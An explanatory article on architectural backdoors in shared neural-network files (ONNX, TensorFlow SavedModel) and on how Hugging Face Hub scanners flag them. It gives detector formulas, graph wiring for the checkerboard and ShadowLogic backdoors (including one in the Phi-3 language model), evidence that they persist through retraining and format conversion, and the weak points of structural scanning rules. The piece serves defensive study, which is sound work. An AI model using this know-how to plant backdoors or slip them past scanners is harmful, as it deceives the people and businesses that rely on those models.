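# Scanning public model repositories for architectural backdoors: what the flags on ONNX and TensorFlow files mean

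## Model files, backdoors and the scanners on the Hugging Face Hub

An architectural backdoor is logic hidden in the structure of a neural network that changes the network's output only when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Since late 2024, automated scanners have looked for these backdoors in files on the Hugging Face Hub, a public website for sharing machine-learning models. When a file matches one of a scanner's rules, the scanner reports a flag, which the Hub shows to visitors.

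One of these flags was on model.onnx, a file in a small text model from a group called Minish Lab. In the discussion *security warning on model.onnx*, the user hugging-joe asked the makers whether they knew that the security company Protect AI had reported an "architectural backdoor" in the file. Minish Lab replied that it believed the report was a false positive, meaning a flag on a harmless file. It pointed to the public script that had produced the file and said the script contained no suspicious branches. It had to guess what had triggered the flag, and suggested the model's "unconventional forward pass" (the computation from input to output). It then closed the discussion. Nobody in the thread described an input that made the model misbehave.

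Palo Alto Networks, the security company that now owns the scanner, explains the flag in two different ways. *Understanding Model Threats* says that a flagged model "contains an architectural backdoor that can compromise a ML model". *Understanding Model Security Rules* says that the same finding means the model has "at least one non-standard path requiring further investigation". The second claim is weaker, because a harmless model could also have a path that needs investigating.

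### What a model file contains

A neural network is a long calculation. Training sets the numbers in it, called weights, but a computer also needs a list of the operations to perform with them. These operations and the data that flows between them make up the network's computational graph. File formats for sharing models differ in whether they store the graph, the weights or both, and whether they can store anything else.

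ONNX, an open format that many machine-learning libraries can export to, carries both. Take a single layer that computes

y = max(0, xW + b)

where x is the input, W a grid of weights and b a list of offsets. In ONNX this layer becomes three nodes. The first applies the operator MatMul to x and W. The second applies Add to that result and b. The third applies Relu, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and its result is y. Each node names its operator, the values it takes in and the values it puts out, and those names are what join the nodes into a graph. The file declares x as the graph's input and y as its output, and it stores W and b alongside the nodes. It can also hold constants, fixed values such as the dimensions of an image or a threshold for a comparison. Nothing in the format records whether a stored number came out of training or whether somebody typed it in.

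A full model may have thousands of nodes, but they all use operators from the same predefined set. This set includes comparisons and conditional choices, which many ordinary models need but which can also be used to build a backdoor. Because the file contains the whole graph, a program can search it for suspicious patterns of nodes without running the model. A rule for finding such a pattern is called a structural signature.

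SavedModel, the format of Google's TensorFlow library, is a folder that holds the graph in one file and the weights in others. It also lists the entry points through which other software may use the model. The graph consists largely of functions, which are named blocks of operations that can call one another. Following the data from input to output therefore requires tracing it through the function calls, whereas a simple ONNX file has a single flat list of nodes.

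Pickle is Python's general way of saving objects, and PyTorch, another widely used library, stores weights in it by default. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle is a sequence of instructions that Python carries out as it loads the file. Some instructions import a function from the libraries on the user's computer, and another calls that function with whatever arguments the file supplies. Hugging Face demonstrates the problem with a pickle that holds one line of text. After a small addition to the file, loading it first runs a program that prints "you've been pwned !" and then returns the original text as usual. The program could have done anything the user's account is allowed to do.

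Hugging Face developed safetensors to avoid this. A safetensors file holds weights and a description of them, but no instructions or graph, so whoever loads it has to get the operations from somewhere else, usually a software library that already contains the architecture. Palo Alto Networks suggests that owners of a model with a suspected architectural backdoor consider converting it to safetensors. Conversion removes the graph from the file, but the backdoor could remain if the operations then come from the original author's own code, which might include the hidden logic. A standard library's version of the architecture would not include it.

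### Backdoors in data, in weights and in architecture

Attackers can plant a backdoor at several points in a model's life. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes three common types.

In data poisoning, the attacker adds examples containing the trigger to the training data, often with false labels. For example, photographs of stop signs with a small sticker might be labelled "speed limit", so the network learns to associate the sticker with that label. In a weight backdoor, the attacker changes the network's parameters directly or trains the finished network further towards a malicious goal. In an architectural backdoor, the attacker changes the network's structure, for example by adding a small group of nodes.

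Data poisoning and weight tampering both put the backdoor in the weights. A network backdoored this way can have exactly the same graph as a clean one, so a scanner that reads only the graph can't detect it. A safetensors file can also carry such a backdoor. An architectural backdoor is visible in the graph, at least in principle, but it is harder to remove. Retraining from scratch on clean data replaces the weights, along with any backdoor in them, but leaves the extra nodes in place. The survey therefore describes architectural backdoors as persisting "even under clean retraining". Researchers have also hidden backdoors outside these three types, in the compilers that translate models for particular hardware and in the software that orders the training data.

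An architectural backdoor does harm by making a model give a wrong answer that someone relies on. The network still only calculates, so it doesn't take over anybody's computer. Palo Alto Networks gives the example of a bank whose model reads cheques and deposits the money. An attacker who controls a backdoor in that model could change the amount that reaches an account. A code-execution threat, by contrast, is a model file that can run programs on the user's machine, and its predictions may be flawless. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* reports that the security company ReversingLabs found two such models on the Hub. Their pickle files contained malicious code that set up web shells, which let someone control a computer remotely, linked to a fixed internet address. ReversingLabs engineer Karlo Zanki thought the models looked more like a test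 of a new method than an active attack.

The two dangers overlap in some formats. JFrog (2025), a software security company, sorts formats by how an attacker can use them. Pickle files can run code on loading, and TensorFlow models can run it on loading or during prediction. For ONNX, which users often regard as safer, JFrog lists architectural backdoors. A SavedModel can carry either danger, so a warning on one is of little use until the user knows which danger it refers to. Palo Alto Networks distinguishes "deserialization threats", which arise on loading, "runtime threats", which arise during use, and "backdoor threats", which cover hidden paths in a model's behaviour.

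### Who scans the Hub

The Hub scans every file in a repository (the folder where a publisher keeps a model) for malware each time someone commits a change, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. The original tools were ClamAV, a free antivirus program, and a scan that lists the functions a pickle file would import and highlights the suspicious ones. The pickle scan reads the file's instructions without running them. It can't detect a backdoor in an ONNX graph, which has no imports to list.

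Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, brought graph inspection to the Hub in October 2024. In *Hugging Face Teams Up with Protect AI*, mcpotato and sean-pai announced that Guardian would automatically scan all public model repositories, but would need time to work through the more than one million already there. Guardian gives each type of finding a code. PAIT-ONNX-200, which marks a suspected architectural backdoor in an ONNX file, was in use by mid-October 2024. PAIT-TF-200, the equivalent for a TensorFlow SavedModel, came later. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) lists it among four detection modules added by April 2025, when Guardian had scanned several million model versions.

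Hugging Face added JFrog's scanner to the Hub in March 2025. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, it is designed to reduce false positives, and when it detects code in a file, it parses the code to check for malicious use. The scanner also has a category for model graphs. JFrog's *ONNX model with architectural backdoor causing unexpected outputs* covers hidden layers and conditional paths that stay inactive until triggered.

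Two more companies have since joined, but neither helps much with architectural backdoors. Cisco updated ClamAV to detect dangerous loading instructions in common model formats, chiefly pickle and PyTorch files, and now provides the scanning of every public file on the Hub. VirusTotal, a large malware database, followed in October 2025. *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* (xcid and bquintero, 2025) explains that the Hub looks up a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all, without sending VirusTotal the file itself. The lookup can recognise a file that VirusTotal has already analysed, but a newly exported ONNX model will have no match, whatever its graph looks like. That leaves Guardian and JFrog as the two scanners on the Hub whose makers say they look for architectural backdoors.

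Guardian now belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which completed its purchase of Protect AI on 22 July 2025 (Palo Alto Networks, 2025). In October, with version 2.0 of its AI security platform Prisma AIRS, the company declared the integration complete (Palo Alto Networks, 2025). Model scanning became a module named AI Model Security. The name has since changed again, and Palo Alto Networks' *AI Supply Chain Security* describes model scanning as one capability of a product that also checks agent skills, the add-on instructions that people give to AI agents. In July 2026 the Hub's documentation still listed the scanner under "Protect AI", and the sample code in Palo Alto Networks' manual still creates an object called "guardian".

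### What a label says, and what it stops

Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC*, an entry in the company's public database of scan results, is an example of what a user finds when following a flag to its source. It covers an NVIDIA system that controls humanoid robots, scanned on 27 July 2026. The "Backdoor Threats" section gives the code PAIT-ONNX-200, the description "ONNX Model Contains Architectural Backdoor" and the result "Suspicious". The entry doesn't explain why the result is only "Suspicious" when the description states that the model contains a backdoor. It also doesn't identify a trigger or the flagged file, although NVIDIA's *GEAR-SONIC* lists seven ONNX files in the repository: an encoder and a decoder for each of three versions of the controller, and a motion planner.

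A repository's overall label can differ from the label on a finding within it. Protect AI's *uwg / upscaler*, a scan from 17 October 2024, labelled the repository "Safe" but its one listed finding, again PAIT-ONNX-200, "Suspicious". By 23 December the overall label had also become "Suspicious", though the finding was the same.

A file on the Hub with neither an "ok" nor an "infected" badge may be waiting for a scan, or its scan may have failed, so a missing badge doesn't mean the file is safe. If a scan rates even one file as unsafe, the Hub displays a warning for the whole repository. Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the file, after which the repository appears as safe again. The third-party scanners also use the grade "Suspicious", which is weaker than "Unsafe".

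These labels warn users but don't block downloads. Hugging Face's documentation describes badges and a warning message and mentions no bar on downloading. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes the measure as "adding a little tag" beside unsafe files. NVIDIA's page still offered its download commands in August 2026, after the flag. People who download from the command line may never see a tag. In the forum thread *Is there any way to get model scan results*, a user with this concern learned that the Hub's API can include scan results with a list of files, but only on request.

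Blocking is a paid feature. Protect AI reserved automatic blocking for Guardian's paying customers, and JFrog sells a proxy that stops downloads of high-risk models. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Secure Your AI Models with AI Model Security*, customers of its current product can set each rule, including the one for architectural backdoors, to block a model or only to warn. One company may therefore block a model because of a flag that another downloader never notices.

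Hugging Face says of its own pickle scan, "It is your responsibility as a user to check if something is safe". Publishers have little guidance on contesting a label they think is wrong. When the owner of a text-classification model asked how to do so in *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, the reply was a guess that pointed to an email address in the pickle documentation. For users who see an architectural-backdoor flag, Palo Alto Networks recommends opening the graph in Netron, a free viewer, or contacting the model's creator if that isn't possible.

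## How a backdoor is wired into a model's graph

Netron displays a flagged file as a diagram of boxes and arrows. A backdoor is easier to spot in the diagram if you know which parts it needs. Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) argue in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* that every architectural backdoor must detect its trigger, carry a signal to a later layer of the network, and use that signal to change the result.

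The detector is a small calculation that gives one value when the trigger is present and another, ideally zero, when it isn't. It has to read data whose meaning the attacker knows in advance. The raw input works because the attacker knows which numbers a red pixel turns into, and the model's final output works because each position in it stands for a known class, such as "hammer". Numbers from the middle of the network are harder to use because their meaning depends on the weights, which the attacker can't know in advance if the victim retrains the model.

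The simplest route for the signal is a path parallel to the main computation, where nothing distorts the signal. Langford and colleagues also describe designs that send it through the main computation. At the end of the route, an ordinary operation uses the signal to add to, multiply or replace the normal result.

One of their constructions takes a single line. Let f(x) be the list of scores that a clean classifier gives to an input x, and let d(x) be a detector that equals 1 when x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The backdoored classifier is

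f*(x) = f(x) × (1 − d(x))

Without the trigger, the bracket equals 1 and the scores are unchanged. With it, the bracket equals 0, so every score is zero and the scores no longer distinguish between classes. This happens whatever weights f contains, so retraining f doesn't help, even on examples that contain the trigger. Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error, and on those examples the output is multiplied by zero, so changing f's weights has no effect on the error.

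This backdoor is untargeted. It ruins the model's answer but doesn't replace it with one the attacker has chosen, as a targeted backdoor would.

### The checkerboard backdoor

Langford and colleagues credit the first architectural backdoor to *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022). In the hardest case that paper considers, the attacker controls only the architecture. The victim copies the model's definition, throws away any weights that came with it, and trains the network from scratch on new data.

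Bober-Irizar and colleagues explain the design using AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. AlexNet's convolutional layers detect local features in the image, a pooling layer averages these down to a grid of fixed size, and the remaining layers turn the grid into class scores. The backdoored version replaces the pooling layer with one that has a second connection, straight from the input image. The new layer does the normal averaging, runs a trigger detector on the original image, and adds the two results. It behaves like the original layer when the detector outputs zero, but a large output overwhelms the real features, and the error spreads through the rest of the network.

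Their first detector looked for a small block of white pixels, but an unrelated white patch could set it off. The second looks for a checkerboard of black and white pixels, three by three, using the formula

A = avgpool[(e^(β·img) − δ)^α] × avgpool[(e^(−β·img) − δ)^α]

Here img is the image, with pixel values from −1 (black) to 1 (white), and α, β and δ are constants. The operation avgpool replaces each pixel's value with the average over the three-by-three region around it. The first factor is large where the region contains white pixels, and the second, which uses the negative of the image, is large where it contains black ones. Their product is large only where the region contains both.

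With the first detector's constants, β = 1, δ = 1 and α = 10, a white pixel contributes (e − 1)^10, or about 224, to the average in the first factor, and a black pixel contributes about 0.01. The two values swap in the second factor. A checkerboard of five white and four black pixels gives roughly 125 × 100, or about 12,400. An entirely white region gives 224 × 0.01, or about 2, and a mid-grey region gives zero.

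The formula's value doesn't depend on how the pixels are arranged, since an average is the same in any order. A sharp edge between pure black and pure white would also give a large value. Accidental activations are a problem for the attacker because they lower the model's accuracy on ordinary images and may let the network learn to resist the backdoor during training.

### Accuracy with and without the trigger

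Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested the design on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The backdoored model classified 80.2% of clean test images correctly, but only 10.0% of the same images with a checkerboard in the bottom left corner, about the same as random guessing. A clean model scored 81.4% without the checkerboard and 77.8% with it, so the pattern itself, which covers nine of an image's 1,024 pixels, reduces accuracy only slightly. Testing the backdoored model on ordinary images would give little reason for suspicion, because it scored only 1.2 percentage points lower than the clean one.

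The figures for each attack come from the best of 50 trained models. This is a reasonable way to measure the threat, because an attacker could also train 50 models and publish the best, but the figures don't show how well a typical attempt would work.

The new backdoor had a real advantage over older ones only when the victim changed the model's weights. On unchanged models, BadNets, an older data-poisoning attack, worked about as well, with 81.2% accuracy on clean images and 10.1% on triggered ones.

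In one experiment, the attacker's model recognised German traffic signs, and the victim fine-tuned it by continuing its training on a much smaller set of Belgian signs. The BadNets backdoor gradually faded. A backdoor made by directly editing the weights disappeared after a single pass through the new data. The architectural backdoor remained, although the wrong class it produced sometimes changed during training.

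Retraining from scratch is a harder test. Bober-Irizar and colleagues put each of the three backdoors into VGG-11, another image classifier, and trained it on CIFAR-10. They then reset all the weights to random values and trained the network to recognise the faces of 12 celebrities. This removed the two weight-based backdoors, and the checkerboard affected those models no more than it affected a model that had never had a backdoor. In the model with the architectural backdoor, the checkerboard still cut accuracy about eightfold, to the level of chance. In the paper's example, this model identified every face with a checkerboard as Will Smith. It was also somewhat less accurate on clean faces. The architectural backdoor also survived retraining on CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs, with 50 training runs for each dataset.

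### What a backdoor needs to survive retraining

Bober-Irizar and colleagues derive three requirements from these experiments. The first is a link from the input to the output, ideally with no trainable weights along it. If the detector fires by accident during training, the network will adjust whatever weights it can to cancel the effect, perhaps by learning a copy of the detector's function and subtracting it. Defenders can also look for this link, and the paper proposes rejecting architectures that have one.

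The checkerboard design doesn't fully meet this requirement, since its signal enters at the pooling layer and still has to pass through trainable layers. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues relax the requirement in the 2023 conference version of *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*. The detector needn't feed the output directly if it rarely fires by accident during training, but it must read the input directly. Detectors that read an intermediate layer consistently failed after retraining, because retraining doesn't put the same features in the same places, even with the same data.

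Researchers modified DARTS, a program that searches for good network architectures, to favour architectures that did worse when the trigger was present. It found some, but the trigger barely changed their predictions, and fine-tuning removed the effect within a few passes through the data. The researchers think the program's building blocks were too limited to express a working backdoor. This experiment also suggests that a lasting backdoor has to be built deliberately, at least with the search methods they tried.

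The second requirement is a detector that doesn't depend on the weights. The checkerboard formula meets this requirement because training doesn't change its constants α, β and δ.

The third, asymmetry, applies only to targeted attacks. Before training, the last layer of an ordinary classifier treats all classes alike. A disturbance earlier in the network therefore pushes the answer towards a class determined by the trained weights, which is why the output in the earlier example was Will Smith. To choose the class, the attacker must connect the signal to one output differently from the others. In the conference version, Bober-Irizar and colleagues added the signal to a single output, and the backdoor then produced the chosen class every time, even after retraining from scratch. But they concentrated on untargeted backdoors, because the altered output layer is much easier to see.

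Langford and colleagues set out to remove the other limits of the 2022 design. Its detector could recognise only a checkerboard, gave small non-zero values on clean images, and used operations that ONNX doesn't support. They built detectors that can recognise any chosen pattern, using logic gates assembled from common network operations without trainable weights. An exact detector stays at zero throughout normal training, so it doesn't affect the training. A clean network and a backdoored one that started from the same random numbers ended up with bit-for-bit identical weights.

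With a precise detector, an attacker can also add a backdoor to a finished model. Langford and colleagues trained a clean ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, to 92.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and then loaded its weights into backdoored versions of the architecture. Accuracy was almost unchanged with precise detectors and fell by 2.2 points in the worst case with an imprecise one. This is closer to how the Hub is used than the 2022 scenario, because many Hub users download a finished model and use it unchanged.

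### ShadowLogic

HiddenLayer, a security company that sells its own model scanner, demonstrated backdoors in finished ONNX models in October 2024, the month Guardian arrived on the Hub. Its report, *ShadowLogic* (Wickens, Schulz and Bonner, 2024), calls the technique novel. Eight months earlier, Langford and colleagues had described adding backdoors after training, but HiddenLayer showed it on several well-known models, including a language model.

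The first was a ResNet that sorts images into 1,000 classes, with a square of red pixels as the trigger. Other software resizes each image and rescales its colour values before it reaches the model, so the detector works on the rescaled values. At every pixel, it makes one comparison per colour channel, checking that red is above 2.15, green is below −2.0 and blue is below −1.79. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, this means an almost pure red, with red of at least 250, green of at most 2 and blue of 0. A logical AND picks out the pixels that pass all three comparisons. The detector then outputs 1 if any pixel passes and 0 if none does.

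The image goes to the detector and to the original network at the same time. After both have finished, the backdoor multiplies the detector's result by a constant that strongly favours one class, and adds the product to the network's scores. In symbols,

s′ = s + t × c

where s is the original list of scores, t is the detector's 1 or 0, and c is a list with a large value for the favoured class. When t is 0, the scores don't change at all. When t is 1, the favoured class wins. HiddenLayer chose "tench", a kind of fish. Because c singles out one class, the backdoor has the asymmetry that a targeted attack needs.

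HiddenLayer tested the backdoored model on 11 photographs, including dogs and a plunger, and it gave the same labels as the original model for all 11. When the researchers added a red square to each photograph, the original model still gave the right labels, while the backdoored one labelled every photograph "tench". The test shows that the mechanism works, but 11 photographs are too few to show how often it would be triggered by accident. The detector responds to a red pixel anywhere in the image, not only in the corner where the researchers put the square, so some ordinary photographs could trigger the backdoor.

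A second version of the ResNet backdoor was triggered by the model's answer instead of by something in the image. It changed "German shepherd" to "Pomeranian" and left other answers alone. The attacker doesn't have to alter the picture, but can't choose which pictures of German shepherds the model will get wrong.

The backdoor for YOLO, which finds and labels objects in video, also reads what the model has recognised. HiddenLayer wanted a trigger that someone could produce in front of a camera, so it chose a person and a cup appearing in the same scene. YOLO has separate outputs for small, medium and large objects, so the backdoor collects the detected classes from all three. If they include both a person and a cup, a conditional operation replaces the normal result with one that omits the person. HiddenLayer writes that the model's performance didn't suffer, but gives no measurements.

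Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft, needed a more elaborate design because it writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The detector compares the prompt with the tokens of a trigger phrase and switches the backdoor on if all of them occur. The model receives the prompt's tokens only at the first step, so the backdoor uses the model's cache, a store of values passed from each step to the next, to record that it is on and which token to output next. At every step, a final operation selects either the model's own prediction or the attacker's token. HiddenLayer used "ShadowLogic" as the trigger phrase, and the model replied "Model has been jailbroken, will now follow all instructions". The backdoor had only substituted this text for the model's own, so the reply isn't evidence that the model's safeguards were gone. Substituted text can still do harm when other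 software acts on it. HiddenLayer's *Agentic ShadowLogic* applies the technique to the related model Phi-4, where the backdoor intercepts the web addresses that the model writes when it calls external tools.

### Fine-tuning and conversion of ShadowLogic models

The 2024 post asserts that ShadowLogic backdoors persist through fine-tuning, but reports no test of this. HiddenLayer published a test the following August, in *Persistent Backdoors* (Ring and Divyanshu, 2025). Ring and Divyanshu took a small image classifier that decides whether a picture contains a person, and asked ChatGPT to add a backdoor to the model's code so that a red square in the top left corner would always produce the answer "not person". This backdoor replaces the model's scores with fixed ones, whereas the one in the ResNet example adds to them.

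For comparison, they also made a conventional backdoor by fine-tuning the clean model on data in which 30% of the pictures of people had a red square and a false label. They then fine-tuned both backdoored models on clean data, as a company might after downloading a model. The table shows each model's accuracy on clean images and how often it gave the attacker's answer on images with a red square.

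| Model in Ring and Divyanshu's test | Accuracy on clean images | Attacker's answer on triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 76.77% | 36.16% |
| ShadowLogic backdoor | 76.77% | 100% |
| ShadowLogic backdoor after clean fine-tuning | 77.43% | 100% |
| Conventional backdoor | 67.39% | 73.82% |
| Conventional backdoor after clean fine-tuning | 77.32% | 35.68% |

The clean model gave the attacker's answer on 36.16% of the triggered images. Fine-tuning brought the model with the conventional backdoor down to about the same rate, 35.68% (last row). Ring and Divyanshu write that fine-tuning more than halved the backdoor's effectiveness and that longer fine-tuning would weaken it further, but by then the backdoor no longer had a measurable effect.

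The conventional backdoor was also a poor example of its kind, because it lowered the model's accuracy on clean images by more than nine points, whereas BadNets lowered it by 0.2 points in the CIFAR-10 experiment. A better one might have lasted longer. The ShadowLogic result comes from one small network and a short training run, but it is easier to trust because it follows from the design. Fine-tuning changes weights, and this backdoor has none. Its detector compares pixels with fixed values, and its replacement scores are fixed too. The same reasoning suggests that it would survive retraining from scratch if the victim kept the altered graph. Neither the 2024 post nor the 2025 one reports trying that, so the experimental evidence on retraining comes from the academic designs.

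Ring and Divyanshu also converted the backdoored model from PyTorch to ONNX, and from there to TensorRT, NVIDIA's format for running models quickly on its chips. The backdoor worked in both formats. Such converters translate a model's operations, including the detector and the replacement, and are supposed to preserve what they compute.

In ONNX form, the clean model's graph is a single path from input to output. The backdoored model's graph has three more branches leaving the input, one for each colour channel. They lead to a group of nodes that selects either the network's scores or the attacker's.

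## The case for flagging suspicious structure without proof of harm

Anyone who opens that graph can see the three extra branches, even without knowing that a red square is the trigger. Protect AI believes a scanner should warn about dangerous features without waiting for proof of harm, an approach the company calls zero-trust. It wrote in April 2025 that Guardian treats code execution "as inherently unsafe, regardless of intent", because attackers can make harmful code look innocuous.

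That passage is about code-execution threats. Protect AI doesn't make a separate argument for architectural backdoors, but most of the reasoning applies to them too.

### Intent, disguise and the cost of a warning

A model file doesn't record why its author added a node. Suppose a factory camera sends a pure red frame whenever its sensor fails, and an engineer adds three colour comparisons to the model so that it outputs "no reading" for those frames. The file would contain almost the same nodes as HiddenLayer's red-pixel backdoor, so a scanner that has only the file couldn't distinguish the engineer's change from an attacker's.

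Running the model doesn't reliably show whether a flagged structure is harmful either, unless the tester knows the trigger. HiddenLayer's ResNet takes images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers per image. If each number has 256 possible levels, there are 256^150,528 possible images, and no test can cover more than a tiny fraction of them. A red square is an easy trigger to guess, but Wickens and colleagues note that a trigger could depend on a checksum (a number calculated from the whole input), or that a second model hidden inside the first could recognise it. A scanner that reported only backdoors with a known trigger would miss most of the carefully made ones.

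The argument about cost can be put as a small calculation. Let p be the chance that a flagged file really contains a backdoor, L the loss from using it, and c the cost of investigating the flag. If an investigation would find the backdoor, a warning is worth having when

p × L > c

If investigating a flagged file costs $200 and a harmful one could cause a $1 million loss, the flag is worth investigating when more than one flagged file in 5,000 is harmful. A scanner could therefore be wrong about nearly every file it flags and still be useful to a bank that reads cheques with a downloaded model. A hobbyist using the same model has much less to lose, so the same flag may not be worth investigating.

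This calculation leaves out the harm a wrong label does to the publisher of a harmless model, and it depends on users still reading warnings after a series of false ones. A flag can also create more work than reading a label. Palo Alto Networks advises customers not to run a model with a suspected architectural backdoor until someone has investigated it, and to discard the model if they don't trust its source.

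Protect AI does have an example of caution helping users. Before CVE-2025-1550 became public, Guardian warned Hub users about models affected by this flaw in the Keras library, which allowed a model file to run code. Protect AI credits detection modules that accept only standard or verified components, regardless of what other components appear to do. However, members of the company's own bug-bounty programme had reported the flaw to it, so private knowledge may explain the early warning just as well as general caution. The example also concerns code execution, and Protect AI's update gives no similar example for an architectural backdoor.

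### From a proposed defence to a scanning rule

The structural rule goes back to the 2022 paper on the checkerboard backdoor, in which Bober-Irizar and colleagues proposed rejecting any architecture with a direct link from input to output. They also suggested looking for unusual components, either by eye or with interval bound propagation, which sends ranges of values through a network instead of single values. This could reveal components whose outputs always stay within fixed limits. These include the red-pixel detector, which can only output 0 or 1, and the sigmoid, a common function whose output always lies between 0 and 1.

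The paper calls these defences "simple heuristics" and does not report testing them. It also says that a backdoor would be much harder to spot by eye in a network designed by automated search, because such networks are already irregular.

Taken literally, the first proposal would reject every neural network, since the output always depends on the input. A link from input to output is suspicious when it has no trainable weights. But the checkerboard backdoor has no such link, so a rule that flagged only those links would miss it.

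Palo Alto Networks cites the paper as further reading on PAIT-ONNX-200. It defines an architectural backdoor as "typically a parallel path from model input to model output", but its public documentation doesn't explain how Guardian finds one, which layers the path must avoid, or whether a path without a comparison or a switch is enough to flag a file. JFrog is equally general about its own ONNX category, which includes structures that "bypass key computations" when a trigger is present. Publishing an exact rule would help attackers avoid it, but without one, outsiders can't check why a particular file matched.

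### How a structural scan works

HiddenLayer has published more about its method. *ShadowGenes* (Schulz and Evans, 2025) describes a scanner that converts files in different formats into a common type of graph and searches it for patterns. The first two steps below follow that paper. The other four illustrate how a scanner could look for a parallel path, and Guardian may work differently.

1. Parse the file. The scanner reads the nodes as data and doesn't perform their operations.
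2. Build the graph. It makes an entry for each node, then draws an arrow wherever one node's output is another node's input.
3. Trace the routes from the model's input to its output.
4. Find any route that skips the main layers, which hold most of the trained weights.
5. Search that route for comparisons with constants, which could detect a trigger, and for operations that select one of two results, which could change the answer.
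6. Report the file if it has the combination of features that the rule describes.

To check whether any route from input to output avoids the main layers, a scanner can delete those layers from the graph and see whether a route remains. This is quicker than listing every route. ResNet-50, a common image classifier with 50 layers, has 16 blocks, each with two paths for the data, which makes 2^16, or 65,536, routes.

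ONNX doesn't mark trained weights, so the scanner has to identify the main layers by their operators. It might count every convolution (Conv) and every matrix multiplication that uses stored numbers (MatMul or Gemm) as a main layer.

### The illustrative rule on two small graphs

HiddenLayer's backdoored ResNet has a main route and three colour routes. In simplified form, the main route and the one for red are:

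input → Conv → … → Gemm → Add → output

input → Slice → Greater → And → Cast → ReduceMax → Mul → Add → output

`Slice` picks out the red values, `Greater` tests them, and `And` combines the result with those for green and blue. `Cast` and `ReduceMax` turn this into the detector's 1 or 0, and `Mul` and `Add` apply the attacker's constant to the scores. If the scanner deletes `Conv` and `Gemm`, the main route breaks, but the colour routes still reach the output.

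The second graph is an ordinary network with a skip connection, which carries data around some layers and adds it back afterwards. Skip connections make deep networks easier to train. A small example has these two routes:

input → Conv → Relu → Conv → Relu → Conv → Add → Gemm → output

input → Conv → Relu → Add → Gemm → output

The shorter route is parallel to the longer one for part of the way, so a rule that flagged any parallel route would flag this network and every ResNet. But both routes begin with the same Conv and end with the same Gemm. When the scanner deletes those two layers, nothing connects the input to the output. The rule should therefore flag a network only if a route from input to output avoids all the main layers.

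This criterion is still too broad. A model that enlarges photographs may resize the input by an ordinary formula and use its trained layers only to add detail. The resized image then reaches the output without passing through a trained layer. Requiring a comparison with a constant would keep this model from being flagged, because resizing doesn't need such a comparison.

Harmless structure is harder to tell from a backdoor in text models. Software often pads short texts with a special token to make all inputs the same length. A model that averages over a whole text must leave out the padding, which it can do by comparing each token with the padding token's number and multiplying the padding entries by zero. This path compares tokens with a constant and skips the trained layers, but it is harmless. HiddenLayer's Phi-3 backdoor also begins by comparing tokens with stored numbers.

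The rule could exclude padding by also requiring the comparison to introduce a stored answer. HiddenLayer's ResNet backdoor meets this condition by adding a constant that favours "tench". The table shows how each added condition changes the result.

| Illustrative rule | Backdoored ResNet | Network with a skip connection | Photo enlarger | Text model that ignores padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than one route from input to output | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |
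| A route that avoids the main layers | Flag | No flag | Flag | Flag |
| The same, with a comparison with a constant | Flag | No flag | No flag | Flag |
| The same, and the comparison brings in a stored answer | Flag | No flag | No flag | No flag |

The last rule sorts these four graphs correctly, but it would miss the one-line backdoor from Langford and colleagues, which multiplies the scores by zero when the trigger is present. That backdoor stores no answer, and the text model uses the same multiplication by zero for padding. To catch it, a scanner must either flag some harmless text models or use information other than the graph's shape.

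HiddenLayer's YOLO backdoor uses an "if" operation to choose between two results, but its ResNet backdoor uses only multiplication and addition, so a rule that searched only for "if" operations would miss it. The YOLO backdoor reads the classes the model has already detected, which means its signal has passed through the main layers. Finding this backdoor would take a second rule for comparisons near the output, where ordinary object detectors also use comparisons to discard uncertain results.

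### What changes for TensorFlow

Palo Alto Networks defines the backdoor for PAIT-TF-200, the SavedModel equivalent, in the same words it uses for ONNX, and it doesn't publish a rule for this format either.

In a SavedModel, a detector could be in one function and the node that changes the answer in another, so the scanner has more work to do before it can search for a path. It also has to repeat the search for each entry point, since entry points can have different inputs and outputs.

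A TensorFlow SavedModel usually stores trained weights as variables and puts fixed numbers, such as thresholds, in the graph as constants. This helps a scanner identify the trained layers, which is harder in ONNX.

The same model can also look different in the two formats. In the blog post accompanying their paper, Schulz and Evans compared ResNet-50 graphs in ONNX, TensorFlow and CoreML, Apple's format. All three graphs split into two branches that rejoined at an addition, then repeated the pattern. But Relu was a separate operator in ONNX and a setting of a general "activation" operator in the other two. The ONNX graph also lacked the batch normalisation nodes, which rescale values between layers, because the export software can merge them into the convolutions. A signature written for one format needs some translation before it will match a graph in another.

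### Lists of dangerous operators

Guardian also checks SavedModel files for individual operators that could be dangerous, wherever they are in the graph. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT TF 300* covers operators outside TensorFlow's standard set, which the scanner reports to alert users to a possible risk. *PAIT TF 301* covers potentially malicious standard operators that run code when someone uses the model. *PAIT TF 302* covers operators that read arbitrary files, which could help an attacker leak data.

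The documentation for *ModelScan*, Protect AI's free scanner, shows an example model that contains both ReadFile and WriteFile. Together, these operators let an attacker read the user's Amazon cloud credentials and write them somewhere else. Lists of suspicious operators also include PyFunc, which calls Python code from inside the graph.

An operator list would miss HiddenLayer's ResNet backdoor, which consists of comparisons, logic, multiplication and addition. Banning those operators would exclude a large share of ordinary models. For example, the pattern that Schulz and Evans use to recognise DeBERTa, a well-known language model, includes Equal, which compares values, and GatherElements, which selects them. A path rule would miss a WriteFile operator in the middle of the main computation.

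Protect AI's argument is more convincing for file access than for parallel paths. An image classifier rarely has a reason to write files, so a WriteFile operator is surprising even before anyone knows what it writes. Parallel paths are common in harmless networks, so finding one is much weaker evidence.

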